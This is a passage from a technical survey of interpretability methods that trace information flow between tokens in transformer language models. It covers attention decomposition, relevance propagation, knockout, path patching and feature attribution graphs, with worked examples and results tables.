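One test of value zeroing used sentences such as "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", where BERT must choose between "do" and "does" and only "pictures" determines the answer. Value zeroing highlighted "pictures" more than the other methods did across the layers, while raw attention highlighted it less than random scores did.

They then replaced each input word with a blank and compared the resulting drop in probability with each method's scores, combined across layers by rollout. The rank correlations are for BERT before and after training on this task.

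| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms with residual and normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Adding the residual connection and normalization described the layer more completely but made the norm scores worse. Even the best correlation is weak. Modarressi and colleagues blame the use of rollout to combine the layers and consider the test naive. Value zeroing gives its most direct evidence about a single layer.

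### Information Flow Routes

For a large language model, a matrix for every layer is too much to read. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita reduce the grid of positions and layers to the part that matters for one prediction:

1. Run the model once and store its internal vectors.
2. Start at the final vector at the last position, from which the model predicts the next token.
3. Write this vector as the sum of its incoming edges. For an attention block, these are the residual connection and one vector for each head and each position it reads. For a perceptron, they are the residual connection and the perceptron's output.
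4. Score each incoming vector with ALTI's nearness formula, and add up the scores of heads that link the same two positions.
5. Keep the edges whose score exceeds a threshold, such as 0.04, along with the nodes they come from.
6. Repeat from step 3 for every node kept, down to the input embeddings.

The threshold applies to each node separately. An edge that supplies 10% of a node is kept even if that node supplies only a small share of the next, so the final graph can contain routes that contribute very little overall.

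The usual alternative is activation patching, which replaces an internal vector with the one from a contrasting prompt and records the change in the output. Researchers had used it to find the heads that GPT-2 Small relies on to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes consisted largely of the same heads, but also included some that were active on almost every prompt. Patching omits those because the model also uses them on the contrasting prompt. Subtracting how often each head appeared in the routes for the contrasting prompts removed these general-purpose heads.

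A second task showed how much patching depends on the contrasting prompts. GPT-2 Small had to complete sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In the original patching experiment, the contrasting prompts used a start year ending in 01. The routes for these prompts contained the same heads as the routes for the task, which makes sense because the model still has to avoid 00. When the start year ended in 00, the heads that compare numbers became less important.

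Computing the routes for 50 prompts of the first task took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on patching. This made it practical to study 1,000 ordinary sentences in Llama 2 7B. Heads that mainly read the previous token were almost always the most important in their layers. Other heads specialised in joining the pieces of a split word, in code, or in non-English text. Which components were important depended more on the current token's part of speech than on the next token's.

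Finding the same heads as patching is encouraging but does not show that the selected edges are necessary. *Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026) tested this in two models that write music as text. It used a version of the edge scores and a separate algorithm to pick the strongest edges behind the prediction of a final chord. These made up less than 6% of the edges between positions. Setting their attention weights to zero destroyed most of the models' ability to predict the chord, while removing the same number of random edges had almost no effect. In the smaller model, though, the selected edges mattered more than random ones in only about three-quarters of the samples. Random edges are also a weak baseline, since most edges in a transformer carry very little.

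### AttnLRP: relevance for products and softmax

Relevance propagation passes the output score backwards in shares that keep the same total. At every attention read, an attention weight multiplies a value, and the model computes both, so the method needs a rule for dividing relevance between them. Ali and colleagues (2022) gave all the relevance to the value, just as the method for LSTMs gave none to the gates. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations for transformers did not pass relevance through the perceptrons. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, add that existing versions ignored the encoding of token positions, so they did not preserve the total.

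Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, also send relevance to the attention weights. Their method needs two new rules, which You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, write out. For a product, each factor receives half. For softmax, with scores $z_i$ and weights $a_i$, the rule comes from approximating the function by a straight line at the current scores:

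$$R(z_i) = z_i \left( R(a_i) - a_i \sum_k R(a_k) \right)$$

Suppose a head gives two tokens scores of 2 and 1, which become weights of 0.731 and 0.269, and their values are the single numbers 3 and 1. The output is $2.193 + 0.269 = 2.462$. If a relevance of 2.462 arrives, it travels back as follows:

1. The first token's product supplied 2.193, so its value and its weight receive 1.097 each. The second token's value and weight receive 0.134 each.
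2. The two weights now hold 1.231. The softmax rule gives the first score $2 \times (1.097 - 0.731 \times 1.231) = 0.393$ and the second score $0.134 - 0.269 \times 1.231 = -0.197$. A constant in the straight-line approximation absorbs the rest.
3. Each score is itself a product of a query and a key, so half of its relevance goes to each. The first token's key receives 0.197 and the second token's key receives −0.098.

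The second token gets negative relevance through its key because attention to it takes weight away from a token with a larger value. Methods that follow only values cannot measure this effect.

The whole calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass. Achtibat and colleagues tested it on LLaMa 2, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5 and vision transformers and reported that it was more faithful than the existing alternatives.

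One of two problems that You and colleagues found is that the product rule depends on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, multiplying the first two numbers first assigns the three numbers relevance scores of 6, 6 and 12, while multiplying the last two first assigns 12, 6 and 6. Setting any one of the numbers to zero changes the result by the same amount, 24. In two small attention networks that compute the same function in different orders, the relevance scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

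The other problem concerns softmax. You et al. applied both versions of relevance propagation to BERT classifiers and compared the scores with the effect of removing each token on its own. They also deleted tokens in order of relevance. The deletion gap in the table is the difference in the model's output between deleting the least relevant tokens first and deleting the most relevant first, so a larger gap is better.

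| Method | SST: correlation with removal | SST: deletion gap | IMDB: correlation with removal | IMDB: deletion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Relevance through values only | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removing each token on its own | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Holding the attention weights fixed greatly improved agreement with single removals on SST but made almost no difference on IMDB. The improvement came mainly from the middle and later layers. You et al. suspect that the straight-line approximation fails when removing a token changes the scores a lot. However, single removals may be an unreliable standard for comparison. On long IMDB reviews (last row), both relevance methods ordered tokens for deletion far better than single removals did, probably because long reviews are repetitive.

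### What a fixed attention pattern leaves out

Norms, ALTI, DecompX, value zeroing, Information Flow Routes and the values-only version of relevance propagation all treat attention weights as constants, so they credit the content a head moved but not whatever caused the head to select it.

A prompt might state that Anna's code is red and Bob's code is blue, then ask for Bob's code. A head at the end of the prompt attends to "blue" and copies it to the output. If the attention weights are held fixed, "blue" receives the credit. The name "Bob" in the question receives none for directing the head there, because it acted through the query. Yet changing this name to "Anna" changes the answer to "red". Value zeroing also holds the attention weights fixed, so removing the name's value vector would not redirect the head.

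Freezing the weights is partly deliberate. Mohebbi and colleagues argue that removing a token's whole vector also changes the queries and keys, so the experiment would no longer measure mixing under the original attention pattern. The SST results also show that leaving selection out can be better than approximating it badly. But sentiment classification is a mild test, because the words that express an opinion are usually also the content the model needs to move. Retrieval tasks depend more on selection, and later work on attribution graphs added ways to explain the attention pattern itself.

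### Content and control in 2026

Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, include both kinds of influence. They start with the direction in the final vector that raises the logit of the word to be explained, and carry that direction backwards through the model. At each head, the direction splits into a content path through the values and two control paths through the queries and keys. The control paths use the difference between a token's value and the average of everything the head reads, the same quantity as in Xu and colleagues' formula for small changes. A token's score is the dot product of its embedding with the direction that arrives at its position.

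By default, values receive half the weight, and queries and keys a quarter each. This is a convention, like the equal split in AttnLRP. When an attention weight multiplies a value, the output depends on both, and no calculation can determine each one's correct share.

Jantsch and colleagues compared ten rankings of input tokens on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They replaced the top-ranked tokens with zeros and recorded how much probability the correct word kept, then repeated the test with all the other tokens zeroed instead. The table gives the second figure minus the first, averaged over different numbers of top-ranked tokens, so higher is better.

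| Method | Factual recall (Known 1000) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | Sentiment (IMDb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Last-layer attention | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Mean attention | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| Rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Gradient | 10.80 | −3.27 | 0.06 |
| Gradient × input | 8.69 | 29.15 | 1.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| Information Flow Routes | −4.27 | 12.35 | −0.51 |
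| DePass (forward decomposition) | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Layer-wise target propagation | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

The new method came first on all three tasks, but the ranking of the older methods is more surprising. The plain average of the last token's attention weights nearly matched it on reading comprehension, where the answer sits in one span that the model can read directly. Rollout did far worse than the attention weights it combines, and worse than random on factual recall. Information Flow Routes did worse than random on two tasks. This can't be entirely because its scores don't depend on the word being explained, since the same is true of the plain average. The comparison did not include ALTI, DecompX, value zeroing or AttnLRP, so how well they work on current language models is less certain than their results on BERT suggest.

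On the task with Mary and John, the method's scores for all 1,024 attention heads correlated at 0.80 with the effects of patching each head, and the two rankings shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The method's speed depended on prompt length. On the SQuAD prompts, it took 129 seconds, while patching and DePass each took about 5,400. Because the method explains logits instead of probabilities, it misses heads that make the right word more likely by suppressing its competitors.

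Varying the balance between content and control gave the most direct evidence on how much selection matters. Scores were best with 50% to 70% of the weight on content for ranking input tokens on factual recall, but with only about 20% for ranking heads and neurons.

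## Blocking and patching paths between tokens, from 2021

Most attribution methods divide the credit for a computation that has already run. Researchers can also pick a route between two tokens, block it or change what it carries, and run the model again. They need to know which routes exist to do this, and Elhage and colleagues worked out how to list them exactly for small transformers.

### A transformer as a sum of paths

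Elhage and colleagues' models have one or two attention layers and no multilayer perceptrons, and their expansion treats the attention weights as fixed. Let $x_i$ indicate which token stands at position $i$, let $W_E$ turn tokens into embeddings, and let $W_U$ turn final vectors into logits. For head $h$, let $W_{OV}^h$ be its value matrix followed by its output matrix. Ignoring layer normalization, the logits of a one-layer model at position $t$ are

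$$W_U W_E\, x_t + \sum_h \sum_{i \le t} a^h_{ti}\; W_U W_{OV}^h W_E\, x_i$$

The term before the sums is the direct path from the current token to the output. It can only capture which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other terms is what one head copies from one token. A second layer adds terms for pairs of heads, in which the later head copies what the earlier one copied. With 12 heads per layer, there are 144 such pairs, plus 24 single heads and the direct path. Unlike rollout, this expansion keeps the heads separate and includes what each path copies.

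An attention head's behaviour splits into two tables. The QK circuit, built from the query and key matrices, gives the attention score for every pair of tokens. The OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV}^h W_E$, gives the effect of each attended token on the logit of every possible next token. The OV circuit does not depend on the attending token, so the head makes predictable mistakes. If one head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

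In a model with two layers, a later head can use an earlier head's output in three ways:

- In V-composition, the later head copies what the earlier head wrote.
- In K-composition, the earlier head's output changes the key at a position, and so whether the later head attends there.
- In Q-composition, the earlier head's output changes the query, and so what the later head looks for.

Only V-composition produces the pair terms in the sum. Q-composition and K-composition change the attention weights, which the expansion holds fixed, so Elhage and colleagues expand the QK circuits separately. In their two-layer model, removing the pair terms hardly affected performance, but K-composition was essential to the most interesting heads.

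### The induction head

Those heads are called induction heads, and they continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, give the prompt "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", where the model splits "Nathan" into the tokens "N" and "athan". The simplest version of the mechanism takes two hops:

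1. At "athan", a head in an early layer reads the previous token and writes a vector that records "the token before this one was N".
2. At the final "N", the induction head's query matches positions that follow an "N". The key at "athan" contains the record from step 1, so the head attends there.
3. The induction head copies the token it finds, which raises the logit of "athan".

The induction head's attention map has one strong edge, from the final "N" to "athan", the token that the head copied. The first "N" may receive no attention from this head, yet replacing it with "J" would remove the match that causes the head to attend to "athan". The earlier head's map doesn't reveal this dependence either, since it shows every token attending to the one before it, whatever the text.

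Rollout multiplies the two heads' weights, so it would give the first "N" some credit, but it would wrongly treat the induction head as having copied content from that token.

### Attention knockout

Nobody can inspect every path in a large model, but it is easy to block a chosen set of edges. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this to study prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by", which a model should complete with "Apple". Their method, attention knockout, sets the attention scores from the last position to chosen positions to $-\infty$ before the softmax, so the corresponding attention weights become zero. They block these edges in every head over a window of neighbouring layers, measure how much the probability of the answer falls, and repeat this with the window at different depths in the model.

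The experiments used windows of 9 layers in a 48-layer GPT-2 and 5 layers in the 28-layer GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts per model that the model had completed correctly. Blocking the tokens that express the relation ("is owned by") lowered the answer's probability by 35% to 45%, with the largest drop in earlier layers. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") lowered it by up to 60%, in the middle and upper layers. The relation had its effect in earlier layers than the subject, whichever came first in the prompt. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last position before information about the subject.

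Most of the subject's information came from its last token. Blocking the last position's access to that token typically cut the answer's probability by 50% to 100%, whereas blocking the other subject tokens usually left it intact.

The word "Apple" does not appear in the prompt, so this late read must carry more than the subject's name. Geva and colleagues translated the vector at the last subject token into vocabulary words and found that, by the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. Cancelling the perceptron updates in ten early layers at that position reduced this share by about 88%, while cancelling attention updates reduced it by less than 30%. So a direct edge can carry the result of a long computation done at the position it reads from.

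*Paths Not Taken* (2025) repeated the knockout and found that relation and subject information reached the last token in layers 10 to 20 for both English and non-English prompts. The source of the subject's information varies more. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), in models based on Qwen, early attention contributes more than the perceptrons do at the last subject token. Researchers have also adapted knockout to Mamba, which has a recurrent state instead of attention.

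Information can get around a blocked window of layers by crossing between the two positions in an earlier layer or by travelling through a third position. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, the prediction hardly changed, although blocking wider windows had a large effect. A small drop therefore does not show that a route is unused. A large drop can also mislead, because blocking the first token of a prompt worsens these models' predictions regardless of what the token is. When Geva and colleagues left the first position open, the largest drop from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%.

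Knockout also changes the edges it leaves open. Suppose a head gives three tokens weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If the first token is knocked out, the softmax raises the other two weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head copies 2.5 times as much from each. The measured effect therefore combines the loss of one token with the amplification of the others. Value zeroing avoids this by leaving the weights unchanged.

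### Direct and total effects

Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output from a contrasting prompt and recomputes everything downstream, so the change in the model's output is the component's total effect.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to isolate the direct effect, in which only the chosen edge changes. To measure a head's direct effect on the logits, one proceeds as follows:

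1. Run the original and the contrasting prompt and store the output of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again, with the chosen head's output taken from the contrasting run and every other head's output held at its original value.
3. Record the change in the logits.

The same procedure can target a later head's query, key or value. To target the query, for example, one inserts only the changed query and lets everything after that head respond. Wang and colleagues let the perceptrons respond in step 2, so "direct" here means that the effect does not pass through another attention head.

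The two effects can differ greatly. Suppose removing head A can change what a later head B adds to the logit of the correct word:

| Behaviour of heads A and B | Direct effect of removing A | Total effect of removing A |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 3, and B does not depend on A | −3 | −3 |
| A adds 3, and B adds 2 only if A is active | −3 | −5 |
| A adds 3, and B adds 2.8 only if A is removed | −3 | −0.2 |
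| A adds nothing itself but steers B, which then adds 2 | 0 | −2 |

### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model prefers the correct name in 99.3% of such sentences, by an average of 3.56 logits. The contrasting prompts had the same structure but three unrelated names. Starting from the logits, Wang and colleagues worked backwards:

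- Three "name mover" heads in late layers have the largest positive direct effects. At the last position, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it. Two other heads do the opposite and lower the logit of the name they attend to.
- Four earlier heads influence the name movers' queries. They read the second "John" and make the name movers attend less to the first "John".
- These four heads depend on heads that act at the second "John" and detect that the name is a repeat. Some of these attend to the first "John". Others are induction heads, which attend to "went", where a previous-token head has recorded that "John" came before.

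The longest route runs from the first "John" to "went", then to the second "John", and then to the last position, where it changes the query of a name mover. This route mostly carries the location of the first "John" rather than the name. Wang and colleagues found that altering only the location signal from the repeat-detecting heads reduced the logit gap by at least 88% as much as patching the four steering heads themselves. Changing the name while keeping its location had less than 8% of that effect. A map of copied content would show "Mary" going to the output but not why the model chose "Mary" over "John".

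Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict how the model would respond to a new input. If the model works by rejecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more mistakes. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

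*Reasoning Circuits in Language Models* (2024) applied path patching to syllogisms and found that one late attention head depended strongly on four induction heads.

### Compensation and missing paths

To check for name movers they had missed, Wang and colleagues removed all three known ones at once. The logit gap fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated. They identified eight of these backup heads, half of which had already behaved much like name movers before the removal. They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

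This corresponds to the third row of the table above. Someone who only removed heads would conclude that the name movers barely matter, while someone who only measured direct effects would overestimate how much the answer depends on them.

Compensation also makes it hard to tell when a circuit is complete. When Wang and colleagues replaced the output of all heads outside their final 26-head circuit with averages, the circuit retained 87% of the logit gap. They then removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For most choices of heads the two behaved alike, but an automated search found sets for which the logit gaps of the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original gap. The circuit therefore leaves out some of the ways the model can do the task.

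Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to arbitrary sets of paths and used it to test the simple account of induction. They fed the original text to the paths that were important under a hypothesis and unrelated text to all the others. If the hypothesis is right, the model's loss on each token should stay the same. They scored the result from 0%, which is no better than assuming that the induction heads do nothing, to 100%, which is a perfect match.

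In a two-layer model tested on web text, the simple two-hop account scored 28.2%, so the mechanism exists but explains a minority of what the induction heads do on ordinary text. Letting the induction heads also use what first-layer heads had copied from the same token raised the score to 48.6%. Allowing matches based on the last few tokens instead of one raised it to 55.2%. One of the two heads also tended to repeat words that often recur, whether or not they followed a familiar token, and including this raised the score to 73.5%.

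### How the replacement changes the result

Wang and colleagues found that setting a head's output to zero gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on its average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over the prompts with unrelated names. This average keeps the sentence structure and removes only the information about which name is repeated.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested GPT-2 Small on the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", which it tends to continue with a number somewhat larger than N. They compared adding random noise to N's embedding with replacing N with a different number. The model normally continues with some number 88.1% of the time. Noise in one particular head lowered this to 82.5%, while patching the same head with a different number gave 88.0%. Changing all heads at once gave 26.9% with noise and 88.1% with a different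 number.

Replacing N with noise removes even the information that it is a number, while replacing it with a different number changes only its value. Heads that only detect numbers therefore look important when N is replaced with noise and unimportant when it is replaced with another number. Both results are correct, but only the second concerns how the model uses N's value.

### Attribution patching

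Patching needs a separate run for every component or edge, which becomes expensive in large models. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once with gradients. If a component's output is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the contrasting one, the estimated effect on an output score $S$ is

$$\Delta S \approx (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial S}{\partial a}$$

This is gradient times input, with the change in the component's output in place of the input. It takes one forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass, so researchers can use it to shortlist components and then run the actual patching on those.

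The estimate fails where a straight line is a bad approximation. Elhage and colleagues note that when an induction head puts nearly all its attention on one token, its softmax is saturated, so the gradient with respect to the key is small. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 7, so the higher-scoring token has a weight of 0.999. If patching removes the difference, the weight falls to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.006. The gradient therefore underestimates the influence of the hop that determines where the head attends, in this case by a factor of almost 80.

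### Direct and mediated reads in audio, video and image models

Models that take audio or images as input are well suited to comparing direct and mediated routes, because the media tokens come before a text prompt. The answer can draw on the media tokens directly or on prompt tokens that already carry information from them. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these routes in four audio models in *Direct or Mediated?*. Over windows of five layers, they blocked the answer from attending to the audio, the prompt from attending to the audio, or the answer from attending to the prompt.

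For transcription, blocking the answer's direct reads of the audio generally hurt performance most. For questions about a recording, blocking either step of the route through the prompt generally hurt more than blocking direct reads. This makes sense because a transcript needs every word in order, while a question can be answered from a summary formed at the prompt tokens. Effect sizes varied a lot between models, and in one model the prompt also mattered considerably for transcription.

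The different routes may help explain why, when Zhang and colleagues joined two clips into one recording, question answering became much worse but transcription errors rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. One model, MiMo-Audio, identified single spoken commands 94.7% of the time but answered questions about two joined commands correctly only 40.7% of the time. A simple classifier trained on the prompt tokens' vectors could still identify the commands with 84.0% accuracy. The information had therefore reached the prompt tokens, and the failure probably came later, when the model had to use it. The knockouts do not confirm this directly, because Zhang and colleagues ran them on standard examples that the models could solve, not on the joined clips.

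*Map the Flow* (Kim, Kim and Han, 2025) found a similar mediated route in video models. Information moved from video tokens to the question's tokens in early and middle layers, then to the last token in middle and late layers. The model first had to combine frames. When Kim and colleagues blocked video tokens from attending to earlier frames in the first half of one model's layers, accuracy on questions it had previously answered correctly fell by 18.0 to 60.8 percentage points, depending on the task. Some answers reversed, such as describing a sphere as moving left instead of right.

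The smallest drops, 18.0 to 24.1 points, were on tasks with two possible answers, where random guessing would have produced a 50-point drop. The model could therefore still solve many of these questions without the blocked edges. Kim and colleagues also saw that information could bypass the block when they used windows of only a few layers, so they used nine layers when locating the routes.

Huynh, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Back to the Question*, give the clearest figures for the two routes. They asked Qwen2.5-VL questions about one image shown with five irrelevant ones, and selected 2,323 questions that it got wrong only because of the extra images. Blocking all text tokens from reading the irrelevant images in layers 9 to 17 corrected 47% of these errors, while blocking only the answer position from reading them directly corrected 3%. The problem was hard to see in the attention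 weights at the answer position, because adding the five images raised the share of attention on images only from 3.6% to 5.1%.

These results differ from Xu and colleagues' finding that the direct route carried a median of 71% of a slot's effect in text prompts. The studies used different models and measurements, but the audio results show that the direct route's share can also vary between tasks within a single model.

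## Attribution graphs over features, and why a head attended where it did, 2025 and 2026

Knockout and path patching can show that information travels between two positions, but they treat a head's output or a position's whole vector as one block. Explaining what the block contains requires smaller units. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) uses features, which are learned units that are active on few tokens and that a person can often label, such as "the word Digital" or "say a sport". Its attribution graphs link the features, input tokens and candidate outputs behind a single prediction.

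### Building the graph

The perceptrons are the main obstacle because their outputs depend nonlinearly on their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce those outputs from a small number of active features. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer. If the reading exceeds a threshold, the feature becomes active and adds a vector to the reconstructed perceptron output at that layer and every later one. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active at each token.

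With features in place of its perceptrons, the model's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. For each prompt they study, Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a closer copy:

1. Run the original model and store its attention weights, the denominators from its normalization steps, and the active features.
2. Replace the perceptrons with the features, and add an error term at each layer and position for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
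3. Treat the stored weights, denominators and error terms as constants.

On this prompt, the copy gives exactly the same output as the original. Every step between two features is now linear, so each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Each contribution becomes an edge. If feature $s$ feeds a later feature $t$, the edge weight is

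$$E_{s\to t} = z_s \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^\top\, J_\ell\, e_t$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_{s,\ell}$ is the vector $s$ writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction $t$ reads. The matrix $J_\ell$ contains the derivatives from the place where $s$ writes to the place where $t$ reads, with attention frozen. It is a sum over every chain of attention heads and residual connections joining the two. An edge in these graphs is therefore direct only in that it passes through no other feature, and it can still include several attention reads through intermediate positions.

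Most features also affect the output through other features. Suppose that a "Digital" feature supplies 20% of the input to the output "DAG", and that a "say DAG" feature supplies 50%. If "Digital" also supplies 30% of the input to "say DAG", its total influence is $0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.35$. To do this for a whole graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1, and put them in a matrix $A$. The indirect influence of every node on every other is then

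$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The first term covers single edges, the second covers chains of two, and so on. The score includes all paths, much like rollout but with features in place of positions, and opposite effects do not cancel in either method.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98% of what remains. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

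### From "Analytics" to "DAG"

The 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph, the word "Analytics" contributes to this mainly through a chain of features:

1. The token activates features for the word "Analytics" at its own position.
2. Attention heads carry their output to the last position, where it activates a "say _A" feature, which favours outputs with A as the second letter.
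3. This feature feeds "say DA_" features, which also receive input from "Digital".
4. Those features feed "say DAG", which raises the logit of "DAG".

Only the second step moves information between positions. To check the chain, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of chosen features in the original model. Reversing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened "say DA_", as the graph predicts. Reversing the single "say _A" feature hardly changed the output, but setting it to minus five times its original value did change it.

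The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph leaves out.

### Error terms and tests by intervention

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of errors. Completeness is the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from features or tokens instead of error terms. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the input tokens. If error terms supply a fifth of every node's input, completeness is 0.8, but only $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, of the influence can be traced back along a chain of three edges.

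Shorter chains therefore improve the scores. On one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement, while transcoders whose features write only to their own layer scored 0.78 and 0.37. On another prompt, "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the single-layer features formed a chain of seven steps that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer. The shorter graph is easier to read, but it misrepresents the original model if that model builds up the signal layer by layer.

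Later work has improved the scores only slightly. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), which lets the number of active features vary between layers, raised the replacement score by 0.04 and completeness by 0.008 over a version with a separate limit for each layer. Learned features may be less necessary than they first seemed. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoders clearly better than neurons, but *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) compared the replacement scores of graphs built from each on 30 prompts. At practical numbers of active units, one family of transcoders beat ordinary neurons and another did not.

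Error terms can hide almost all of a model's computation on unusual text. When a prompt written in scrambled capitals and misspellings asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show what had triggered the model's refusal.

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in turn on 20 prompts. The indirect influence of one feature on another, as calculated from the graph, had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect. Indirect influence also predicted effects on the output better than single edges did, so the longer chains contain information about the model. Predictions got worse with distance from the change. One layer later, the copy and the original responded in similar directions (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew over further layers.

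These experiments froze the attention weights in the original model as well, so they could not detect any effect that works by redirecting attention. The agreement is therefore not evidence about the graphs' largest omission. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, including researchers from Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the method.

### When attention is the whole explanation

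Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The attribution graph for this completion has strong edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output but does not show why the model chose that word. The reason involves the first "Aunt", which comes just before "Sally" and so made "Sally" a match for the second "Aunt", as in the induction heads described earlier.

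The same thing happens with a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but does not show how the model determined that 1945 was correct. In cases like these, Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless".

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, supplied the missing part. Before the softmax, an attention score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend linearly on the residual stream. Suppose that the vector at the reading position is a sum of features $f_i$, each already multiplied by its activation, and that the vector at the other position is a sum of features $g_j$. The score then splits into pairs:

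$$\Big(\sum_i f_i\Big)^{\!\top} W_{QK} \Big(\sum_j g_j\Big) = \sum_{i,j} f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

The matrix $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The attention score is a sum of terms that each pair a query-side component with a key-side component, where the components on each side are the active features, a bias and an error term. These terms are called QK attributions. If 100 features are active at each position, there are 10,000 feature pairs, so Kamath and colleagues sort the attributions by size and examine the largest.

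### Which head carried an edge

QK attributions help only if one knows which heads to examine. In a transcoder graph, two features can be many layers apart, and the number of head-to-head routes between them grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by using sparse autoencoders, networks that express a vector as a sum of a few learned features, to find features in the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then joins neighbouring layers and crosses at most one attention layer.

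The contribution of head $h$ to an edge, called its head loading, is

$$z_s\, z_t \left(u_t^\top W_{OV}^h\, u_s\right) a^h$$

where $z$ and $u$ are the activation and direction of the source and target features, and $a^h$ is the head's attention weight between their positions. The cost of this design is that edges through the perceptrons are no longer linear. Kamath and colleagues estimate them with gradients, which may hold only close to the input in question.

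For "Aunt Sally", they traced the computation backwards in two stages:

1. A small set of heads carried "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores came partly from a general preference for names and partly from a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature in the key at "Sally".
2. Other heads had given "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came before it. Their scores came mainly from a "first name" feature in the query at "Sally" and a "title before a name" feature in the key at "Aunt".

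To test the first stage, they removed the "aunt or uncle" features from the keys of only the 3% to 10% of heads with high loadings. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts instead. They suspect that they needed so many heads because other heads compensate when some stop attending. When they froze the remaining heads' attention, fewer than half as many heads were enough.

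Sometimes the answer depends on which heads attend to a token. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the relevant features drew on features at "banana", and the differences between those source features did not explain the answer. However, one set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted, and a different set did so when it did not. When Kamath and colleagues replaced "yellow" with "red" in the queries of these heads only, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

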